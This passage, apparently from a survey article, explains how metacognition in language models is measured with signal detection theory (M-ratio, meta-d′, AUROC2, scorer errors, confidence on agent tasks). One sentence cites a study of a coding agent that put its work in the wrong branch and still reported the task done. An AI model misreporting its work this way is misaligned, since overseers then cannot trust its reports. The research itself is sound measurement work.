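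This clustering makes some scores unstable. Expected calibration error sorts ratings into bins, and a small change in the boundaries can move many identical ratings to another bin. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the error was 0.115 with bins of equal width and 0.078 with bins that held equal numbers of answers. AUROC2 counts pairs with the same rating as half, so many ties pull it toward 0.5. Meta-d′ should depend less on how many different ratings a model uses, but fewer ratings leave fewer points to fit. In an extreme case from Kumaran, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on one set of questions, which left almost no variation to analyse.

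One remedy combines stated confidence with token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model writes "95", and it gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The expected digits are 8.7 and 3, so the confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 3 = 90. Another answer rated "95" might come out at 93, which would break the tie. This calculation treats the digits as independent, which is not strictly correct.

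Dai and Wang instead tried different confidence scales. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the highest average M-ratio across seven models, at 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0–100 and 0.70 for 0–5. With a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

These are not standard M-ratios, though. The standard d′ is calculated from responses to two kinds of stimulus, but some of these questions had four options and others asked for a number. Dai and Wang instead calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how often confidence exceeded a cut-off on right and wrong answers. This is close to the "type 2 d′" that Barrett, Dienes and Seth found to depend heavily on where the cut-off lies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explicitly uses type 2 d′, with yes-or-no judgements as the confidence ratings, because meta-d′ requires a two-choice task.

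The cut-offs alone could create an apparent effect of scale. Dai and Wang converted all ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and used cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.95. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, but (95 − 60)/40, or 0.875, on the 60–100 scale. If a model gave 95 on both scales, the 0.90 cut-off would therefore class its answers as high confidence on the first and low confidence on the second. The 0–20 scale also lowered GPT-5.2's expected calibration error, which doesn't depend on these cut-offs, from 0.08 to 0.05, but that is evidence of better calibration, not of better sensitivity.

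### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean used real two-choice tasks, so they could apply the standard meta-d′ model. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks:

- **Sentiment:** is this sentence or phrase positive or negative?
- **Origin:** does this sentence come from speech or writing?
- **Missing word:** has someone deleted a "the" from this sentence?

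The model received each text in a new conversation and gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each estimate used 20,000 trials for the sentiment task and 10,000 for the others.

| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
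| Origin | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Origin | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Origin | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The nine M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90. All were clearly below the ideal value of 1, even when Servajean and Servajean treated differences of about 5% as too small to matter.

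GPT-5's and DeepSeek's M-ratios did not differ significantly between tasks. DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.69 for sentiment and 0.71 for missing words, even though its d′ was 3.24 for sentiment and only 1.26 for missing words. Because the missing-words task was much harder for DeepSeek, its AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to 0.57, which could be mistaken for a collapse in self-monitoring. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 for sentiment to 0.77 for origin and 0.69 for missing words, though the difference between the last two was not significant.

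Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation with d′ was 0.9 for AUROC2 and 0.45 for the M-ratio. With only nine values, 0.45 is too low to distinguish from chance.

The two measures can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC2 on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the origin task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences were statistically significant. DeepSeek's ratings were more informative in absolute terms, with a meta-d′ of 2.25 against Mistral's 1.77, so they would be more useful for deciding which answers to double-check. But DeepSeek's task was easier, with a d′ of 3.24 against 2.30, so an ideal observer's ratings would have been more informative still, and DeepSeek's used a smaller share of the available information than Mistral's did.

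Along with the difference in d′, the way the models used the rating scale contributed to the reversal. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral gave almost all its ratings at two of the five levels, which lowers AUROC2 by creating ties. With a continuous scale and no preference for either answer, an ideal observer with DeepSeek's meta-d′ would have an AUROC2 of about 0.83, and one with Mistral's would have 0.77, a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.14. More than half of DeepSeek's advantage in AUROC2 therefore seems to come from how the models used the scale.

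### When one error costs more than the other

An experimenter can also test whether a model takes uncertainty into account without asking for a rating. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean gave the same models the same tasks, but some prompts warned that one of the two answers, "S1" or "S2", carried a high risk. An observer who heeds the warning should give the risky answer only when the evidence for it is strong, which means moving the criterion c. For the origin task, the criterion was:

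| Model | Warned about "S1" | No warning | Warned about "S2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

GPT-5's criterion shifted far in the right direction in all three tasks. With the d′ of 2.3 from the first experiment, a model with a criterion of −1.21 calls about half of the S1 stimuli "S2" to avoid the risky answer. With a criterion of 1.00, it calls only 2% of them "S2". The other two models' criteria usually shifted in the right direction too, but by less. Mistral did not respond to the warning about "S2" in the origin task, and DeepSeek did not respond to the warning about "S1" in the missing-word task.

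Signal detection theory also gives the best size for the shift. If the two stimuli are equally common and a wrong "S2" costs k times as much as a wrong "S1", the criterion that minimises the expected cost is

c = ln(k) / d′

A criterion of 1.00 with a d′ of 2.3 would be ideal if a wrong "S2" were about ten times as bad as a wrong "S1". Servajean and Servajean tested only the direction of the shifts, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were too cautious or not cautious enough.

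A model could also follow a warning without using its uncertainty, by switching a random share of its answers, but this would lower d′. If an unbiased observer with a d′ of 2.3 switched half of its "S1" answers to "S2" at random, its d′ would drop to about 1.4. In 23 of the 27 comparisons between prompts, d′ showed no clear change of meaningful size, which suggests that the models mostly switched answers for which the evidence was weak. This argument is weaker where the criterion hardly moved, because a little random switching would barely affect d′. It also doesn't hold for GPT-5 in the missing-word task, where d′ under the warning about "S1" differed by about 40% from its value under the other two prompts, so the warning changed how well the model told the stimuli apart as well as which answer it preferred.

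### How far to trust the M-ratios

Random error is small in the first experiment, but more trials can't fix any errors that come from the assumptions behind the estimates. Some ratings were almost never used. In the origin and missing-word tasks, GPT-5 gave the lowest rating once in each set of 10,000 trials, so its M-ratio is almost no evidence of how it would use the bottom of the scale.

In the sentiment task, Mistral and DeepSeek were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest confidence rating, which they did on 1.9% and 0.8% of trials, respectively. Servajean and Servajean explain that this can happen when the criteria are in certain positions. With the prompt that had no warning, Mistral's answer criterion was 0.39, so it would answer "S1" when the evidence was 0.2. But with a d′ of 3.27, S2 is nearly twice as likely as S1 to produce that evidence, so the answer would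 be right only 34% of the time. A preference for one answer can therefore push accuracy below chance at low confidence, even if the ratings are sensible.

The high d′ in the sentiment task is a bigger concern. A d′ of 3.24 corresponds to about 95% accuracy, and Rahnev excluded human participants above that level because their scores can be unstable. Servajean and Servajean doubled the number of trials for this reason, which gives roughly 1,000 errors per model. But people had labelled the sentences as positive or negative, and a wrong label would cause a confident correct answer to be scored as a confident error.

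Even a few wrong labels matter when real errors are rare. If an ideal observer had a d′ of 3.5 and 1% of the labels were wrong, the measured d′ would be 3.3. The M-ratio would be about 0.81 if the observer gave high confidence to evidence beyond ±1, and about 0.59 if the cut-offs were ±1.75, even though the observer's self-monitoring is perfect. Label errors could therefore explain some of the gap between the models' M-ratios and 1 in the sentiment task. They are less likely to explain why Mistral scored 0.90 and DeepSeek 0.69 on the same sentences, unless the two models' cut-offs were very different.

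Unequal variance could also lower the ratios. In Maniscalco and Lau's simulation, it gave an ideal observer an M-ratio of 0.86, the same as GPT-5's in the sentiment task. Equal variance is especially doubtful for the missing-word task, where the model has to report whether something is absent. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that showing two alternatives side by side would make equal variance more plausible.

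The "noise" in the evidence is also harder to identify for a model than for a person. A person can respond differently to the same picture on two occasions, but a model that always picks the most probable answer responds to it the same way every time, so the variation must come from differences between the stimuli. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether signal detection theory still describes such a model. They made many images of equal difficulty that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the positions of objects, and asked two-choice questions about contrast, size or shape. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

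Even among images of equal difficulty, the models were more likely to be right when the gap was larger. Signal detection theory also predicts that as the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct answers and fall on errors, because when a model gets an easy stimulus wrong, the evidence must have only slightly favored the wrong answer. The models showed this pattern in every visual comparison but one, where confidence on errors stayed flat. Two of the models also showed it when they judged which of two cities had more people, though Qwen 2.5 7B was right only 62% of the time. In questions about blurred scenes with several objects, the gap still predicted correctness, but confidence on errors did not fall. Kumaran and colleagues consider this result unresolved because nobody knows how blur affects the evidence the model uses.

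These results support applying the theory to simple comparisons. However, they concern the scores behind the answers, not the stated ratings that Servajean and Servajean collected. Ordinary sentences also vary in many more ways than the images did. A mix of very easy and very hard sentences could inflate the M-ratio, as it does in human experiments, whereas the label errors would lower it.

The difference between the models' M-ratios might also reflect their settings, because GPT-5 could reason before answering while DeepSeek ran in a mode without explicit reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment worse, so it is unclear whether reasoning would raise or lower a model's M-ratio.

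The narrow intervals around the M-ratios also don't account for how the results might vary with the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to models' judgements of AI-written text, the models' answers often depended on the order of the options. Servajean and Servajean suggest several changes that could affect their own results, such as asking for the confidence rating in a separate prompt or submitting many sentences at once.

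All three tasks asked the models to classify short pieces of English text. A steady M-ratio across them shows that a model's efficiency can stay about the same when difficulty changes a lot, but it is much weaker evidence that efficiency would be the same for arithmetic, images or medical diagnosis. Three models are also too few to test for domain generality in the sense used for people.

### Smaller studies and models that make no errors

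A test of medical reasoning gave a far lower M-ratio. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* tested whether GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, could tell Alzheimer-type decline from cognitive problems caused by depression in invented patients. The 108 trials with a definite answer gave a d′ of 3.46, a meta-d′ of 1.07 and an M-ratio of 0.31. Accuracy was 93.5%, so the estimate depends on only seven errors, and the low M-ratio is weak evidence that the model made very poor use of the available information. All seven errors were Alzheimer-type cases that the model attributed to depression. Because there were no errors in the other direction, the exact d′ depends on a standard correction for empty cells.

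The scores are also hard to reconcile. AUROC2 was 0.88, but an unbiased ideal observer with a meta-d′ of 1.07 would reach only about 0.67. The paper treats the M-ratio as exploratory and relies mainly on AUROC2. The pattern of errors is more informative than either score. Five of the seven errors occurred in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting evidence, where accuracy was 44% but average confidence was 73%. The model's confidence fell when information was missing but not when it conflicted.

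GPT-5.5, a later and stronger model, made no errors on the same 108 trials, so AUROC2 was undefined. Its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence, but without errors we can't tell whether it would have been lower on wrong answers. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar ceiling effect when it tested whether models could tell word pairs they had completed themselves from pairs they had been given. Every model in the first experiment recognised all of its own pairs, so differences in d′ came only from mistakes about the other pairs.

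Liu and colleagues report that larger models generally have better metacognitive scores, but the evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than nine billion parameters and from commercial models of undisclosed size. Testing this on newer models will require tasks on which they still make enough errors. Harder cases near the boundary between two diagnoses could provide such tasks, if experts can agree on the right answer.

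## What can be measured when a model answers open questions?

Servajean and Servajean could compute a standard M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) because each of their texts was one of two kinds, and the model had to say which. Most questions that people ask language models don't restrict the answer in this way. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model can reply with any string of words, and there is no second stimulus that it could have confused with the question. Liu and colleagues note that measures from signal detection theory usually need either a restricted set of answers or an outside judgement of whether each answer is right, so extending them to open answers is less direct.

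### Why meta-d′ loses its meaning

The usual workaround is to relabel the data, treating right answers as one stimulus and wrong answers as the other. Confidence above a chosen threshold counts as the response "correct", confidence below it as "incorrect", and the distance from the threshold serves as the confidence rating. Standard software run on the relabeled data returns a d′, a meta-d′ and an M-ratio.

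But d′ and meta-d′ then measure the same thing. Suppose confidence follows one normal curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, with the dividing line halfway between them. The relabelled d′ is the distance between the two curves. The software estimates meta-d′ from the spread of confidence on each side of the line. The same two curves produce that spread, so the estimate is the same distance.

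| Distance between the curves | AUROC2 | Relabelled d′ | Relabelled meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three models get a perfect ratio, although confidence is almost useless in the first and very informative in the third. Each row would also look the same whether the model got 20% or 90% of the questions right. Dividing by d′ corrects for difficulty in a two-choice task because d′ measures how well someone does the task. After relabelling, d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the division cancels out metacognitive sensitivity.

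Relabelled ratios from real data differ from 1 because of sampling error and the shapes of the curves, for example when one curve is wider than the other.

Some researchers consider relabelling usable with caution. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, defends it as "functional, not literal" because signal detection theory is used only to break performance into parts, as in medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification, without assuming that a language model perceives a stimulus. This is a good defence of using the theory to describe how far apart the confidence curves lie, but not of using the M-ratio, which needs a separate measure of how well the model did the original task.

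Relabelling would have a clear meaning if the model also judged whether its answer was right and then rated its confidence in that verdict. Then d′ would measure how well the verdicts distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and meta-d′ would measure how well the confidence ratings distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. But the ratio meta-d′/d′ would measure how well the model monitors its verdicts rather than its answers.

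### Cacioli's three versions

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, ran the largest test of this kind in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave 224,000 answers to factual questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions collections. The models were Mistral, Gemma-2, and two versions of Llama-3, one trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") and one not ("Base"). They had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

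Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token)

where L is the number of tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its total probability is 0.36, but its average log-probability corresponds to 0.71 per token. Without the division by L, long answers would nearly always look less confident than short ones.

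The first version of the study relabelled the answers and reported M-ratios for each subject. Later versions replaced the M-ratios with meta-I2r, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. The second version reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Mistral had the highest meta-I2r, at 0.328, and Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest meta-I2r.

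Cacioli then checked the automatic scorer against 1,830 human judgements. The scorer marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's, largely because it penalised wordy replies. It understated Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. In the third version, which used a corrected scorer, Mistral's meta-I2r fell to 0.206, the third highest of the four models, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link between accuracy and meta-I2r. Their rank correlation is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. The original correlation of −1.00 was already weak evidence, because four models would fall into a perfectly inverse order by chance one time in 24.

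### How a scorer can create metacognition

A scorer that marks correct answers wrong at random makes a model's confidence look less informative than it is. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions and have an AUROC2 of 0.80, but the scorer marks 53% of the first model's correct answers wrong and 26% of the second's. The first model will seem to be right on 28% of questions, with an AUROC2 of 0.67, and the second on 44%, with an AUROC2 of 0.72.

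Mistral's score was too high before the correction. Random misses would not explain this, so the scorer probably missed mainly correct answers with low confidence. Such errors can produce a high score even when confidence is unrelated to correctness. For example, a model might get 60% of questions right, give short answers to half of them and long answers to the rest regardless of whether it is right, and have lower confidence in the long answers. Its true AUROC2 is 0.50. If the scorer rejects every long answer, all the answers marked correct have high confidence, most of those marked wrong have low confidence, and the measured AUROC2 is 0.86.

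Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, used seven scorers to grade four models' answers on four question sets. Some scorers counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer, some compared meanings numerically, and some used another language model as a judge. Changing the scorer changed which confidence measure came out best. Answer length, used as a confidence score, did about as well as serious methods under many of the word-overlap and similarity scorers, but came last under the judge models.

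Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the judge models agreed best with their ratings. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judge models, but warn that a judge needs to be checked against human ratings on each new task. If the same model supplies both the confidence and the verdict, its errors in the two may be related, which would again inflate the score.

Cacioli's corrected scorer still rejects some right answers. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences between models could therefore change if these errors were corrected.

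### What the corrected labels show

On TriviaQA, meta-I2r now ranges from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for Llama-3-Base. It also varies by subject:

| Subject | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Geography | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| History and politics | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Arts and literature | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
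| Sports | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Pop culture | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Science and technology is the weakest subject for all four models, though only just below geography for Gemma-2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this pattern does not show that the models have less insight into their scientific knowledge, because meta-I2r still depends on accuracy, and a scorer may miss more correct answers in a subject where they can be phrased in many ways.

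Cacioli also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The model gives each possible token a score, z, and a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose in all four models. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, meta-I2r changed by less than 0.03 in three models, but by 0.10 in Llama-3-Base, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

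The most practical test is to let a model abstain. Cacioli measured how much accuracy rose when a model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. The last column of the table compares this gain with the largest gain possible if confidence had perfectly predicted which answers were correct.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on the confident half | Gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
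|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26 | 55% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24 | 59% |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17 | 47% |

Across the four models, the order of the gains matched the order of meta-I2r. The match is partly expected, because both come from the same answers and both measure how well confidence sorts them. A less accurate model also has more room to improve. Llama-3-Base could have gained 48 points and Gemma-2 only 37. As a share of the possible gain, Llama-3-Instruct gained more than Llama-3-Base. Someone choosing a model to use would probably care most about the third column, where Llama-3-Instruct is also ahead.

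AUROC2 ranked the four models in the same order as the more elaborate meta-I2r on both question sets, and Cacioli accepts that AUROC2 would have supported the same conclusions. Correcting the labels, however, made a large difference to the comparison.

### The shape of the confidence curves

Two models with the same AUROC2 can still differ in a way that matters when a user sets a strict cut-off. For any cut-off, a researcher can find the share of right answers above it and the share of wrong answers above it, and convert both to z values. If both curves are normal, the points for different cut-offs lie on a straight line, the z-ROC, and

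slope = (standard deviation of confidence on wrong answers) / (standard deviation on right answers)

A slope below 1 means that confidence varies more on right answers than on wrong ones, perhaps because the model retrieves some facts easily and others only barely. With an AUROC2 of 0.76 and a cut-off that accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model with a slope of 0.78 would keep 35% of its right answers, while one with a slope of 1.18 would keep only 20%. These are the lowest and highest slopes among the four models on the corrected labels.

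Cacioli's earlier companion study of signal detection covered three of the four models and reported much lower slopes, between 0.52 and 0.84. It found that the two instruction-trained models had more uneven curves than people usually show in recognition memory, where the slope is about 0.80. That conclusion rests on the faulty scorer. The main study also tested both models, and no slope on its corrected labels is below 0.78. Different ways of grouping the confidence scores may explain some of the change.

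A check in the companion study found that the scorer missed 30.1% of correct answers. Cacioli assumed that the misses were uniform and would not affect comparisons between models. The later finding that the rate differs greatly between models undermines this assumption, so the study's comparisons between models need redoing.

The study's claim that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better than Llama-3-Instruct was already doubtful. It is based on d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal variance, which was 1.97 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama-3-Instruct. But Mistral had the lower AUROC2, at 0.713 against 0.773. If the curves were normal, these areas would imply a d_a of only about 0.8 for Mistral and 1.06 for Llama-3-Instruct. Grouping the scores differently lowered Mistral's d_a to about 1.5, so the fitted value depends heavily on analysis choices that have nothing to do with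 the model.

The study's main hypothesis was that changing the temperature would act like changing a person's criterion, shifting how readily the model gives confident answers without changing how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC2 rose with temperature in every model, by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest settings. Cacioli's explanation is that a person sees the same picture whatever the rewards, whereas a model may write a different answer at a different temperature. This explanation is sound. Comparisons within one model are more reliable than those between models, but still not fully reliable, because a model may become wordier as the temperature rises, and the scorer would then miss more of its correct answers.

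The correct answers listed in TriviaQA had no higher average probability than the models' own wrong answers, though their average was clearly higher than that of randomly chosen wrong answers. Cacioli infers that the fluency of a model's own mistakes raises their probability and so hides a real signal of truth. This is plausible, since a model can give a correct answer a low probability because of its phrasing. But many of the answers that the scorer marked wrong were actually correct, and these would have high probabilities too.

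### M-ratios under two number formats

The other companion paper still relies on relabelled M-ratios. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave the same 3,000 questions to two versions of Llama-3-Instruct, one using roughly 5 bits per weight and the other roughly 16. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

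| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC2, 5 bits | AUROC2, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, while the AUROC2 ranking of subjects stayed the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, but the paper's own figures yield −0.2. Cacioli concludes that quantisation changes the pattern of M-ratios across subjects because it affects d′ more in some subjects than in others, and advises using AUROC2 if a model may later run in a different format.

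The advice is good, but the evidence for an effect of quantisation is thin. All the d′ values were below 0.9, and some were below 0.5, where M-ratios are unstable. When two retrained versions of the model were compared on science questions, the 95% interval for the difference in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42, which is about one and a half times as wide as the scores were large (0.54 and 0.59). A new sample of questions also changed the M-ratios as much as a new format did. For the same model in the same 5-bit format, the M-ratio in science was the lowest of its scores (0.79) in the first version of the main study and the highest (1.35) on the new questions.

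The results also confirm that, after relabelling, d′ reflects AUROC2 rather than task performance. In the 16-bit format, the model answered 70% of science questions and 65% of arts questions correctly, yet d′ was lower for science (0.46 against 0.56). A measure of task performance should have been higher for science. In all eight combinations of subject and format, d′ was close to the value calculated from AUROC2.

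Cacioli discovered the discrepancy after an attempt to improve the model's self-monitoring failed. Cacioli had identified science as the weak subject from the first version's M-ratios, and so trained the model on 651 examples that raised its confidence in correct science answers. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ did not improve. A larger gap between the averages doesn't help if the two confidence distributions also widen and overlap as much as before. Cacioli attributes the failure to the change of format, but an unreliable diagnosis would be enough to explain it. The diagnosis may still have been right by luck, since science is also the weakest subject on the corrected meta-I2r and on AUROC2 in both formats.

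### Other ways to separate self-monitoring from skill

In 2025, Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, proposed DMC, a framework for separating a language model's self-monitoring from its skill. The model answers two-choice questions and gives its confidence, which the researchers sort into levels. They calculate d′ from the answers, fit the equivalent of meta-d′ to the ratings, and compare the two. They also require accuracy to rise with each confidence level. A signal detection model with equal variances and ordered cut-offs already guarantees this, so the requirement is redundant, and DMC is close to an M-ratio fitted by least squares.

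Wang and colleagues report that DMC scores varied far less than other measures on eight datasets. When models simply stated their confidence, the average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.009 for DMC and 0.73 for AUROC. The AUROC figure is odd because scores between 0.5 and 1 cannot vary that much. Either some models scored far below chance, or the calculation used something other than the raw scores. Low variation also doesn't prove that DMC is valid, since a measure that gave every model nearly the same score would vary even less. To use DMC, the researchers had to convert multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones, so it can't be applied to open answers.

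Researchers can also check whether a model responds sensibly when asked about its confidence before they compute any score. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed this idea from personality tests, which include scales that detect people who answer carelessly or to make a good impression. Twenty leading models answered 524 items and decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. Six indices flagged suspicious patterns, such as keeping nearly every wrong answer, withdrawing correct ones, or responding the same way throughout.

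Among the models that passed, the average correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being right was only 0.18. Among those that failed, it was −0.20, but this contrast is partly a result of how the models were screened, because one of the indices is designed to detect such inverted monitoring. More worryingly, 12 of the 20 models had profiles that changed depending on whether the experimenter asked for the judgement before or after the answer. Results from a single way of asking are therefore weak evidence about a model.

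Researchers also measure hallucinations (confident false statements) and refusals as signs of metacognition. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* argues that a drop in hallucinations is not strictly a gain in metacognitive ability. A model could hallucinate less because it has learned more facts or become more reluctant to answer, without getting any better at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

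Open questions have an advantage over multiple-choice ones because lucky guesses are rare. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, examined how such guesses distort gamma and d_a in people. Weak performers guess more, so their self-monitoring looks worse than it is.

All these measures require someone to call each answer right or wrong, and open answers often fall in between. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) sorts them into eight classes. When people classified the replies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B to 1,000 questions, they found all eight. The paper's automatic score averaged 91 to 99 for replies that matched the reference exactly, but only 71 to 80 for those that reworded it. A researcher who set the pass mark at 85 would therefore count many correct replies as errors.

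There is no agreed level of confidence that a model should have in a partly correct answer. If a model names the right battle but the wrong year and states 60% confidence, it may be unsure of both the battle and the year, or sure of one and doubtful about the other. AUROC2 and meta-I2r can't distinguish these cases. A separate confidence rating for each claim would distinguish them, if the researcher can divide the answer into claims and check each one.

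## How can an agent's judgement of its own work on long tasks be measured?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by reading files, editing code and running tests. Liu and colleagues note that people can judge their own performance before, during or after a task, and researchers can question an agent at the same points. What counts as one trial depends on what the agent judges:

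| What the agent judges | When | One trial | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will I complete this task? | Before starting | One attempt at a task | Test the final result |
| Will this plan work? | Before acting on the plan | One plan | Carry out the plan, ideally several times |
| Was this step right? | After the step | One step | Label the step as right or wrong |
| Will this attempt succeed? | During the work | One checkpoint in an attempt | Test the final result |
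| Is my finished work right? | After finishing | One finished attempt | Test the final result |

A sound plan can fail because the agent carries it out badly, so one attempt can't show whether the agent judged the plan well. Single steps are even harder to check, because a long task usually has many valid solutions and there may be no single right step. For this reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) scores confidence against the final outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, which is to call a step right if the agent can still succeed after it. Nobody can observe this directly during the work, so a researcher would have to restart the agent from that point, probably many times.

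### Why the methods for people are hard to apply

A person can judge hundreds of striped patches in an hour, while a single attempt at a coding task can take an agent 15 minutes. Studies of agents therefore often have few trials. If an agent succeeds at 22 of 100 tasks and its AUROC2 is 0.60, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74. Asking for confidence 50 times during each attempt doesn't solve this problem, because all 50 ratings share one outcome.

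Steps also depend on one another, so their confidence ratings can't simply be multiplied. In an example from Lin and colleagues, both steps of a task succeed only if the same coin lands heads. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated for single steps. Multiplying the two ratings gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

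chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 81% if they are independent and 85.5% if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Using either figure as the chance of completing the task assumes that one failed step ruins it, but agents often notice an error and try again.

Attempts differ in length, which can make a useless confidence signal look good. Suppose successful attempts always take 5 steps and failed ones always take 50. A counter that lowers its "confidence" by one point at every step would have an AUROC2 of 0.95 over all steps, because most steps in failed attempts come after step 5, when every successful attempt has ended. Hathidara found this problem in recordings of a small agent in three simulated environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the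 output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The agent's stated confidence, after training to improve it, scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85.

Success can also be partial. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had put the work in the wrong branch. An agent that reports 80% confidence in such work could mean that there is an 80% chance everything is finished or that 80% of the work is finished. Researchers need to define success in advance and ask the agent how confident it is that its work meets that definition.

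An agent also gains evidence as it works. When it sees its tests pass, for example, it has information that it lacked when it wrote the code. In human experiments, evidence that arrives after the answer can push the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) above 1. Agents normally get such evidence, and long tasks, like open questions, usually don't allow a meaningful M-ratio anyway. The agent experiments below measured calibration, sensitivity or the truth of the agent's reports, not metacognitive efficiency.

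### Tasks of mixed difficulty

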